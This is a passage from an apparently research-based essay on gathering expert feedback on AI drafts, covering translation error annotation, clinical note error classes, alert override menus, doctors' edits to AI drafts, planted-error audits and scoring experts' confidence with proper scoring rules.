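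Even when the same person annotated twice with MQM, only 29% of errors overlapped with an error marked on the other occasion. The category also matched for 19% of all errors, and the severity matched for 17%. So when people marked the same place twice, they chose the same category about two-thirds of the time and the same severity about 58% of the time. Because two-thirds of all errors were minor, random labels would agree on severity about 56% of the time. On this rough calculation, people repeated their category labels more consistently than the severity labels, but ESA drops categories and keeps severity.

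When the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, ESA annotators also highlighted fewer of these errors than MQM annotators did (56% compared with 76%). The overall score still fell in most cases, 86% with ESA and 78% with MQM, so Kocmi and colleagues consider the missed highlights less important. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but the missed highlights matter a lot to a developer who wants to know which words were wrong. The MQM annotators' experience may also explain part of the gap in highlighting.

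Large evaluations have mostly used ESA, the lighter method. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used it for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated. For 2026, WMT planned to use a contrastive version of ESA, in which annotators see several translations of a text at once. In its task for automatic error checkers, the error category is an optional field that doesn't affect the results. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) still describes both MQM and ESA as de facto gold standards.

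The contrastive version saves more time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators assess Japanese translations singly or in groups of up to four. The translators took 78 seconds per passage when they saw one translation at a time and 54 when they saw three. The average gap between two annotators' scores narrowed from 20 points to 17. But the translators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so part of the time saved may come from less thorough marking.

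Both methods can miss what matters once translations contain few obvious mistakes. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) argues that they give accuracy too much weight, because ESA's instructions are about preserving meaning and most major errors in MQM concern accuracy. It proposes an alternative, RATE, with five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A heavy weight on accuracy suits a discharge summary but is less suited to a letter to a worried patient, which could have every fact right and still be badly wrong in tone.

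### Using error classes to improve clinical notes

Clinical notes need different error categories. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe CREOLA, a platform on which doctors compare AI-written notes with consultation transcripts. They worked for Tortus AI, which was developing the note-writing system they tested. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each and recruited 50 doctors. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

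A hallucination in CREOLA is text that the transcript doesn't support. It can be a fabrication (an invented fact), a negation (a denial of something clinically relevant), an unsupported claim about a cause, or a contextual error that mixes up unrelated topics. The doctors sorted omissions by whether the missing information was about the current problem, the patient's history, or the explanation and plan. They marked an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

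They found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%. Fabrications made up 43% of these and negations about 30%. The omission rate, 3.45%, is a share of the sentences in the transcripts instead (1,712 of 49,590). Comparing the two percentages therefore understates how much more common omissions were. The average note had about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions.

Major errors made up 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That holds for an individual error, but the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, so a hospital that focused on hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

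The counts guided changes to the prompt (the instructions the model receives) and to the workflow around it. The table shows the number of errors in 25 notes before and after three of these changes.

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed prompt | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Model first extracts a list of facts | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
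| Better instructions for notes with fixed fields | 4 → 3 (including minor) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

The more detailed prompt required the model to include all important negative findings, such as "no fever", and to list each drug with its dose, frequency and purpose. Extracting the facts first made every kind of error more common, and the team rejected it. Fixed fields eliminated the major omissions but hardly changed the number of hallucinations.

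These results show which version did better on 25 consultations, but not which instruction was responsible, because the more detailed prompt also had a new template and no longer warned the model that every decision was a matter of life or death. The team tuned and tested its prompts on the same small set of consultations, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. They also tested only one model, GPT-4.

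CREOLA also has no class for a note that faithfully repeats a doctor's mistake. If the doctor in the consultation prescribed 5 mg of apixaban for the 84-year-old woman who should get 2.5 mg, a note with "5 mg" would pass. The annotators could mention such a problem in the free text explaining each label, but it wouldn't appear in the error rates.

### Reminder or suggestion?

The response format can affect what people report. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Annual Meeting*, nurses reported 11 of 15 response categories significantly more often when they could tick several options than when they answered in free text.

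One explanation is that a list helps people remember. A nurse who writes a sentence may mention only what first comes to mind, and the list reminds her of other things that are equally true. But ticking a box takes almost no effort, and an option on an official form can look like an expected answer, so people may tick things that they wouldn't have thought worth mentioning or that only roughly fit.

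A difference in frequency fits both explanations. Researchers could separate them by comparing the answers with an independent record of what happened, or by including an option they know is false and seeing how many people tick it. I expect both effects in most forms, though their relative size probably depends on how well people remember the event and how hurried they are.

Reviewing an AI draft has an advantage over a survey because the text is available to check. For each category a reviewer ticks, software can prompt her to highlight supporting passages, like the excerpts in McDonnell and colleagues' web-search experiment.

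Error counts from a checklist are not comparable with counts from free text. If a hospital replaces its comment box with a checklist and reports of missing information double, the model may be no worse. A checklist can also reduce reporting when each entry takes several steps. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that MQM annotators skipped some minor errors to avoid the work of classifying them.

### What happens to "other"

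Hospitals have long used menus to record why doctors disagree with a machine. Prescribing software warns about problems such as drug interactions, and a doctor who wants to go ahead anyway overrides the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list. She has to deal with the menu in the middle of another task, before she can complete the prescription.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Prescribers chose "other" as their reason 98 times but explained it only 18 times. Their most common choice, at 44%, was "will monitor as recommended", which records an intention but not whether any monitoring followed. The researchers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate. A model trained to treat every override as a valid correction would learn to withhold warnings that patients needed.

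Menu choices can be even less informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides of medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where the menu had 11 options. Staff gave no reason for 38% of the overrides. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which records that someone approved the decision but not why. They typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". People who only want to dismiss an alert are apparently as careless with a text box as with a menu.

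Haste is one problem with fixed menus, and another is that the right option may be missing. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* compares menu choices with written comments for an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 60% of the time. Apart from "other", the override menu listed only what the doctor would do next: repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose.

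Doctors gave different reasons in the 98 written comments: another physician was responsible, the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, they disagreed with the recommendation, or the alert disrupted their work. The menu data alone would suggest that doctors mostly meant to act later. The comments point to faults in the alert itself, although the doctors who wrote them may have been the most dissatisfied.

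Clinicians at different hospitals choose similar reasons from the menu when they override an alert. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, common choices included "will monitor", "patient tolerated before" and "other", with or without an explanation.

### Writing first and coding later

A hospital can instead let clinicians write what they like and sort the comments afterwards. In a pilot in the summer of 2025, 26 clinicians, mostly doctors, tried an AI tool that summarises hospital patients' charts. They could fill in a short form and add comments. A language model, Gemma 3, then split each comment into separate points and assigned each point to one of three broad groups: overall verdicts, tasks (such as summarising lab results) and features (such as links to sources). It then gave each point a narrower label derived from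 the comments and classified the point as positive or negative. Physicians reviewed the output while the team refined the prompts.

The tool produced 783 summaries, and clinicians filled in the form for 172 of them. They rated 107 as helpful and free of errors. Among the other 65, the most common complaint was "inaccurate/omitted information", a category that combines two problems. Comments on 124 summaries yielded 331 points and 44 labels, which were more specific than that category and easier for a developer to act on. For instance, 21 of the 26 labels about lab results were negative, as were all six about date stamps.

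Several things can go wrong in the coding:

- Splitting a comment can separate a complaint from its condition. "The dose is wrong if she still weighs 52 kg" might become a plain report of a wrong dose.
- A model that invents its own labels may divide one problem between "missing labs" and "incomplete results", or merge two problems under one broad label. A second run may produce a different list, which makes it hard to compare one month with the next.
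- The model can misread the tone. "No missing drugs this time" is praise, despite its wording.
- It may supply a reason that the clinician never gave, much as Llama 3 invented corrections when it had only a rejection to work from.

The pilot team doesn't report how often a person would have coded a comment the same way. Some of its conclusions also rest on very few comments. For example, it lists the summaries of a patient's care team as a strength based on six labels, only three of them positive. Six complaints about date stamps could all have come from one doctor among the 26 participants.

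Coding also can't recover what people didn't write. Most of the 783 summaries received no comment, and the nurses' answers suggest that people leave out things they would have ticked on a list. But if the hospital keeps the original comments, it can check a sample by hand and recode all of them when it finds that a category was missing, which it can't do with a tick next to "other".

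## What happens when experts edit an AI draft?

Few clinicians write comments about a draft unless someone asks, but a doctor who signs a discharge summary has to correct it first. Software can store both the draft and her corrected version without any extra work from her. The meaning of her edits depends on whether she retyped the text herself or told the model what to change, and on why she left the rest of the draft alone.

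### Editing the text or instructing the model

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods with nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital. The doctors averaged 11.6 years of experience, and each performed at least ten cataract operations a week. They answered 144 common questions from cataract patients, such as whether to rest completely after surgery. Three doctors answered each question, for a total of 432 answers.

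The doctor wrote one answer in an empty box ("write") and produced another by directly editing a draft by GPT-4o, now an old model ("edit"). For the third, the doctor typed instructions, and the model revised its own draft and highlighted the changes ("instruct").

| | Write | Edit | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
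| Average time for a changed answer | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Editing was fastest overall because the doctors left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. Changing a draft took about as long as writing an answer from scratch, but the two tasks are not quite comparable. The drafts that doctors changed may have answered harder questions, and the edited versions were still about three times as long as the answers written from scratch. Judging from the averages, doctors spent about 21 seconds on an unchanged draft in the edit condition and 25 in the instruct condition, enough time to read about 60 words once.

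Two other doctors from the study rated each answer without being told which method had produced it. They rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer better than the handwritten ones on accuracy, completeness and likely harm. They also judged instructed answers significantly less harmful than edited ones, with no significant difference in accuracy or completeness. The blinding was probably weak, because a 90-character answer is easy to tell from a 350-character one. Since most of the AI-assisted answers were unedited drafts, the ratings reflect GPT-4o's writing more than either way of editing it.

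Most of the edits cut or added material rather than fixing mistakes. The researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 rewordings. Doctors cut repetition and closing lines such as "consult your doctor". They changed dollars to rupees and added advice to avoid dusty places. One of the errors they corrected was an instruction to fast for six hours, which suits general anaesthesia. Cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two.

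The method also affected what a correction recorded. A GPT-4o draft for patients stated that no needle goes into the eye during surgery. One doctor rewrote the sentence to explain that surgeons do use needles for some steps. Another, in the instruct condition, told the model to remove the first sentence. Both edits removed the false statement, but only the rewrite included the correct information.

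### Why did instructing feel lighter but take longer?

The doctors rated instructing as the least demanding method, mentally and physically, and writing as the most demanding. When they asked for an addition, the model placed it and matched the grammar of the surrounding text. It could also change every sentence that repeated the same point, while a doctor editing by hand had to change them one at a time. Nine of the directly edited answers had slips in grammar, punctuation or tone, and none of the instructed ones did. Three doctors worked on their phones for one session, and all three preferred instructing there because selecting and deleting text on a small screen is awkward.

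When a draft needed changing, however, instructing the model took 35 seconds longer than editing. The 51 changed answers required 134 instructions, an average of 2.6 each, and two answers needed seven. For each instruction, the doctor had to decide what to ask for, type it, wait, read the result and check that nothing else had changed. Deletions were the most common type of edit, and removing a sentence is easier than describing which one to remove. Five times, the model did something the doctor hadn't intended, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third. Doctors who rejected a whole draft sometimes typed out the complete answer as an instruction.

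Sharma and colleagues think part of the delay came from unfamiliarity, which practice would reduce. The workload ratings covered every answer in a condition, including the 65% of instructed drafts that the doctors accepted unchanged. The doctors may therefore have rated the workload as light partly because they had little to correct.

### When one correction changes several fields

Instructing the AI works better when one fact determines many others. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that let people correct food records an AI had generated from meal photos. If the AI had mistaken almond milk for dairy milk, the user could say so by text or voice, or pick the right drink from a list of suggestions. The system then updated the food code, portion options, weight and nutrients together,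 and the user checked the new record before accepting it. With the conventional method, people searched a database for the right food and adjusted the portion themselves.

Thirty people from a university community corrected five records with each method. Stating the correction took 251 seconds for all five, 21% less than the 318 seconds for searching and editing. Clicks fell by 51%, from about 44 to 21. Median workload fell from 55 to 36 on a 100-point scale, and 27 of the 30 people preferred stating the correction. Time fell less than clicks did, probably because people still had to phrase the correction, wait for the system and check the result.

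The experiment measured how easily people could enter a correction they already knew. Participants received the correct ingredients and preparation on a card and had to judge only the portion size. Everyone used the conventional method first, so practice may have helped them with the new one. The two methods also ran in different apps with different food databases, so the way people stated corrections may not explain the whole difference. In the final records, the average calorie error was lower with the new method (72 kcal compared with 103), and the errors in protein, carbohydrate and fat did not differ significantly.

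Discharge summaries have linked information too. The apixaban dose might appear in the medication list, the plan and the patient instructions. A doctor who corrects it by hand in one place could leave "5 mg" in the other two, whereas a single instruction to the model could update all three. The model could also change something she never mentioned, so she needs to see every change. Comparing only the first and last versions would attribute the model's accidental changes to her, so the system has to keep her instruction as well.

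### Checking suggestions one by one

Another approach is to divide the AI's work into separate suggestions and let the expert decide on each. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The tool, FeedbackWriter, used GPT-4o to check each essay against about 35 items in a grading rubric. For each item, it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. The teaching assistants could reverse any judgement and insert, edit or ignore any comment. Each used FeedbackWriter for one assignment and a version without AI for the other.

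Grading took about as long with the AI as without it. According to Lu and colleagues, a main reason was that the assistants checked the suggestions one by one and edited them by hand. But in that time they gave more comments on first drafts, 10.5 per essay instead of 6.6 in the first assignment and 15.1 instead of 7.5 in the second. Students who received the AI-assisted comments also revised their essays better, by half a standard deviation. However, the researchers scored the essays with the same GPT-4o rubric checks that had generated the suggestions, and these students did no better on a later test that people graded.

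By the paper's overall count, the assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and corrected 11.3%, though its average of 2.8 reversals per essay implies a correction rate nearer 8%. Lu and colleagues cite the 88.7% as support for using the AI's scores to measure essay quality. But the assistants could see each judgement before settling on their own, and could keep it by doing nothing. When an expert scored a sample of 60 essays, the AI's judgements matched the expert's on 84.6% of items. The assistants may have let some wrong judgements stand, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the essays and graders differed.

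Reversals fell from 4.7 per first draft in the first assignment to 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics, which is plausible. But the groups swapped conditions between assignments, so different assistants checked the AI the second time, and they may have been less willing to overrule it.

### What does an unedited draft mean?

When a doctor leaves a draft unchanged, the stored text doesn't show why. She may have checked it and agreed, disagreed but decided the difference wasn't worth an edit, signed in a hurry, or read carefully and missed a mistake.

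One of the eye surgeons described the second case, in which a draft told patients they could wash their head a week after surgery. He would have said two weeks, but he left the draft alone because it was "not completely wrong". As more doctors accepted the same default, it could become the hospital's standard advice without anyone having chosen it. Some doctors welcomed more uniform answers, but another worried that the drafts were changing how doctors thought.

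The number of edits also depends on the setting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used AI-drafted replies and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. So many of the cataract drafts may have gone through unchanged because the questions were general, whereas a reply to a particular patient often depends on that patient's record.

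Planted errors give a more direct measure of what reviewers miss. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), twenty primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so some of the missed errors must have been in drafts they did edit. A change to one sentence is therefore weak evidence that the doctor checked the others.

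Experts are less likely than novices to accept a wrong AI suggestion, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged trust. Choosing a category is also a different task from editing prose, so the drop may not be the same size when experts edit drafts.

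Fluent writing may discourage edits too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers made fewer edits to AI-written abstracts overall, although those with doctorates edited them more. The paper attributes this to less experienced authors mistaking fluency for quality. Frequent AI users edited no differently from others.

The more errors reviewers catch, the more likely it is that a draft they leave unedited is correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and that doctors never change a correct draft. If they catch a third of the errors, 67 of the 967 unedited drafts still contain one, or 6.9%, compared with 10% before review. If they catch 90%, the rate among unedited drafts is 1.1%. A developer who wants to treat unedited drafts as good examples therefore needs to know what share of errors the reviewers catch.

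The assumed error rate of 10% may be low for some products. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion study, *One note in three* (2026), which found at least one verified failure in 31% of 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from simulated consultations. Not all of these failures would harm a patient.

### Are missing facts harder to notice?

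A missing allergy is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong dose, because there is nothing on the page to compare with the chart. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that legal drafts have the same problem. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but can only discover that the draft has overlooked a controlling case by redoing the research. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other healthcare, also concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

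The experimental evidence is less clear. According to Fox and colleagues, doctors in a study by Biro's team, which planted errors in drafts, caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Four faulty drafts would be too few to establish whether doctors catch both equally often, and doctors may notice some kinds of omission much more easily than others.

Many omissions are also unimportant. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. An expert who leaves such an omission unedited might be making a reasonable judgement about what to include.

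### Why an edit does not always indicate an error

Edits can also mislead a model by adding information it was never given. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 US consultations in which clinicians edited notes from an AI scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result she had seen elsewhere, or something a colleague had told her. This would make the note more accurate, but if developers train a model on such edits without filtering them, it may learn to invent results.

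Other edits are matters of house style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved surgical history under its own heading and removed repetition. Judged by the number of changed words, a reorganised note would look far worse than one with a single wrong dose.

### Finding the errors that reviewers miss

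Human review is still worthwhile. *For the record* cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Several measures could show how well a particular group of reviewers performs, or catch some of the errors they miss.

Errors planted in copies of old drafts can reveal tired reviewers and help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, and correct 35 real ones in the same batch. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the batch contained about 35 / 0.7 = 50 real errors, and about 15 are still there. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be about 41 to 73. Planted errors that are too obvious would make the reviewers look better than they are. The hospital must also keep the altered copies out of patients' records.

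The studies by Biro and Dratsch used wrong AI output to measure how often people catch it. They did not test whether regular exposure to planted errors makes reviewers more careful. It might, or it might just teach them to look for the kinds of error the hospital plants.

**Required confirmation.** Software can refuse to finalise a summary until the doctor has confirmed its most dangerous items. FeedbackWriter used a mild version of this. Its comment boxes started empty, so students received only comments that an assistant had inserted or written. The assistants inserted AI-drafted comments 3,141 times and comments from earlier semesters 1,348 times, and then modified 806 of these. An inserted comment is better evidence of approval than a judgement that nobody reversed. But the trial didn't test pre-filled boxes, so it can't show how many bad comments the empty boxes prevented.

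The hospital staff who typed "CCCC" to get past a warning would presumably tick a confirmation box just as quickly. It would be harder for a doctor to enter a dose without thinking if she had to do it before seeing the draft's dose. If she typed 2.5 mg and the draft had 5 mg, the software could flag the difference. Doing this for every line would take too long, so someone has to decide which items justify the time.

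That decision needs written rules. Fox and colleagues had pairs of AI models grade the importance of clinical details. Agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with a written one, although the second test also used a different pair of models and different details. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate sets of findings. Their grades matched the existing ones exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

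If two doctors review a draft and each independently catches a third of the errors, together they catch 1 − (2/3)² = 56%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because an error that is hard for one doctor to see is often hard for another. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved the draft may also read it less carefully. Still, the blinded ratings in the cataract study suggest that a second review is useful. Doctors rated 12 of the 288 AI-assisted answers as harmful, although a colleague had already reviewed and submitted every one.

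AI is a cheaper second reviewer, but it is worse at detecting missing information than added or altered information. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking a language model to check clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. They measured how often the model scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered information, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. Neither rewording the instructions nor taking a vote among several answers made the model good enough at detecting omissions to be usable.

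It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of answering the open question "is anything missing?". One version did this in a single request and flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of correct notes. Another used separate steps and flagged only 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of correct notes, but it also identified the missing fact and stated how serious the omission was. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, as when a drug is absent from the medication list but mentioned in the patient's history.

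## How should an expert be asked for a confidence level?

A confidence question should specify a claim that someone can later check. "How sure are you?" doesn't specify one. Suppose a doctor changes an AI's recommendation from apixaban 5 mg to 2.5 mg and answers "90%", but the patient turns out to need a different drug. She was right to reject 5 mg but wrong to choose 2.5 mg, and nobody can tell whether 90% was a good answer because the question didn't say which of those judgments it was about.

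A question that can be scored would be "What is the probability that a pharmacist who checks the full chart against the US label before discharge will find that 5 mg twice daily is the wrong dose for this patient?" It specifies the claim, the evidence, the deadline and the person who decides. The pharmacist could be mistaken, so it is better to ask about a plain fact when one is available. In the version of the case with two recorded weights, 58 kg and 63 kg, and a normal creatinine, the dose depends entirely on the weight, so the doctor can instead give the probability that the patient will weigh 60 kg or less when a nurse weighs her tomorrow.

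The confidence level should also refer to the same claim whether the doctor accepts or rejects a line of the AI's output. If she is asked how confident she is in her decision, "80%" means a 20% chance that the line is wrong when she accepts it, but an 80% chance when she rejects it. Always asking for the probability that the line is wrong avoids this, and lets her accept a line while recording a 10% chance that it is wrong.

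People can misread a question even after its wording has been checked. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 76 people with varying expertise were asked 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous. One participant estimated that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey, then changed the answer to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. The researchers attribute most of the very large improvements on that question to clearing up misunderstandings. An answer that looks very overconfident may come from somebody who misread the question, so a hospital should try its wording on a few doctors first.

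### Words, ratings, percentages and odds

The same claim can have several kinds of answer.

| Format | Example for "5 mg is wrong" | Can the answer be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Likely" | Only if each word has a stated range |
| Rating scale | "4 out of 5" | Only if each point has a stated probability |
| Percentage | "90%" | Yes |
| Odds | "9 to 1" | Yes, since 9 to 1 is the same as 90% |
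| Yes/no/unsure | "Yes" | Partly, because "unsure" has no fixed probability |

Many professionals prefer to state their confidence in words, but they don't agree on what the words mean. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Most people seem fairly consistent in how they use a word, though context can change it. Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO intelligence staff.

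Radiologists' reports are full of phrases that express uncertainty, such as "may represent". *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) treats each phrase as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number, fitted to a survey of how radiologists understood the phrases. MIT News describes the distribution for "may represent" as a broad bell centred on 50%. As an illustration, Wang and colleagues suggest a Beta(2, 2) distribution for "maybe". It peaks at 50%, but about 31% of the distribution lies below 25% or above 75%, so a "maybe" in a correction record could stand for quite a strong opinion.

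Averages hide much of this disagreement. In *Communication in radiology*, a study at a cancer centre, "suggestive of" received an average certainty score of 7.8 from radiologists and 7.6 from the doctors who read their reports, but individuals varied widely. The similar averages are reassuring for a department's reports as a whole, but less so for a single correction, which depends on how one doctor uses the phrase. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) points out that context also matters, since "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty.

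Hedges that experts add unprompted are a poor substitute for asking how confident they are. *CheXthought* (2026) analyses more than 100,000 written rationales for readings of chest X-rays. Its published percentages imply that rationales without a hedge agreed with the original radiology report about 42% of the time, compared with about 37% for rationales with one. The original report may be wrong, and a "may" or "likely" could refer to a finding that nobody disputed. A reader can't tell which claim the expert is unsure about. Asking "how sure are you?" has the same problem because it doesn't specify a claim.

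Putting numeric ranges beside verbal confidence terms helps readers interpret the terms as intended. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports an experiment in which 1,202 people read an intelligence assessment that used NATO's verbal probability scale. Their interpretations matched the scale significantly better when they saw numeric ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw only words. The participants were online workers, so the result concerns how readers understand the terms, not how analysts choose them.

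The numeric range for a probability term has to appear where people are already looking. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that access to a separate conversion table reduced misreadings only slightly, and *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that readers often ignore such guidelines. One format tested in the 2019 paper puts the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A correction form could show the range on each confidence button.

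Defined terms can also make experts' reports more decisive. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, reviewers compared the wording of scan reports with set certainty thresholds. The share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0% without anyone looking at the scans again, so some of the apparent doubt had come from loose wording.

A rating such as "4 out of 5" ranks judgements by confidence, but 4 might mean 70% to one doctor and 95% to another. If a project keeps the ratings until the outcomes are known, it can work out how often each doctor's 4s are right. Ratings do seem to be informative. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* cites a study in which radiologists' certainty scores for appendicitis correlated strongly with what pathologists found after surgery.

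Experts should be asked how confident they are in a particular judgement, rather than how confident they are in themselves. On the reef questions, people's 0-to-10 ratings of their own knowledge of a subject did not correlate significantly with their accuracy. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* also reports that more confident people are no more accurate on average, but that confidence in a particular judgement may be informative.

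Percentages are the simplest format to score, though the layout of the question can influence the answers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked roughly 180 people on his courses for two probabilities: that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had declared themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and that more than 2 million had. People who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average to both. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number you have just seen. A slider that starts at 50%, or a display of the model's own confidence, could have the same effect on a doctor, so an empty field is safer.

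The options offered also affect the probabilities people give. O'Hagan asked another group how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. With a single option for "less than 60", the average probability was 7.7%. When he split that range into two options, their combined average was 10.4%. The group was small, but the result fits earlier research in which people spread probability too evenly over the categories they were shown.

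Odds are useful near certainty, where percentages look deceptively similar: 97% is about 32 to 1, while 99% is 99 to 1. An imaginary bet can help an expert who has trouble choosing a number. She chooses between winning £100 if the pharmacist finds that 5 mg is wrong and winning £100 if she draws a red ball from a bag with 90 red balls and 10 white ones. If she prefers the bag, her confidence is below 90%. She can change the number of red balls until she has no preference. The bet works well in training but is too slow to use for every correction.

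Yes/no/unsure is the quickest format, but one doctor may click "unsure" whenever she is less than 95% certain, and another only when she has no idea. The form could set the threshold: "Choose 'unsure' if you think there is more than a 10% chance that you are wrong." At least 90% of the definite answers should then be right, and a hospital can check this. However, an answer given with 91% confidence would still look the same as one given with 99%.

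### Why honest answers should get the best score

A proper scoring rule gives an expert her best average score when she reports what she believes. The Brier score, where lower is better, does this by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the doctor believes that a claim has probability p and reports r. If the claim is true, she loses (1 − r)². If it is false, she loses r². Her expected loss is therefore:

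L(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Multiplying out the first form and regrouping the terms gives the second. Its last term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on what she reports. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so an honest report always has the lowest expected loss.

Scoring by absolute error, the plain distance between the report and the outcome, looks equally fair but isn't. The expected loss becomes:

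A(r) = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r

If p is above 0.5, this keeps falling as r rises, so the best report is 1.0. If p is below 0.5, the best report is 0. For a doctor who is 70% sure, the expected losses are:

| Report | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A hospital that scored its doctors by absolute error would be training them to claim certainty.

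The Brier score has limits as an incentive. A doctor who believes 70% and reports 80% adds only 0.01 to her expected loss, so she has little reason to be exact. Expected loss is also higher on hard cases, even when she reports honestly. It is 0.25 when she is 50% confident and about 0.03 when she is 97% confident. Comparing doctors by their scores is therefore unfair unless they have reviewed similar cases, and it could lead them to avoid difficult ones. If there is a prize for the best score, a doctor may improve her chance of winning by exaggerating her confidence, even though this worsens her expected score.

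### Four questions for a quantity

Some corrections replace a prediction of a number that nobody yet knows. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for five days, and the doctor thinks nine is more likely. A single percentage can't describe her uncertainty, because the stay could be a little or a lot longer than nine days.

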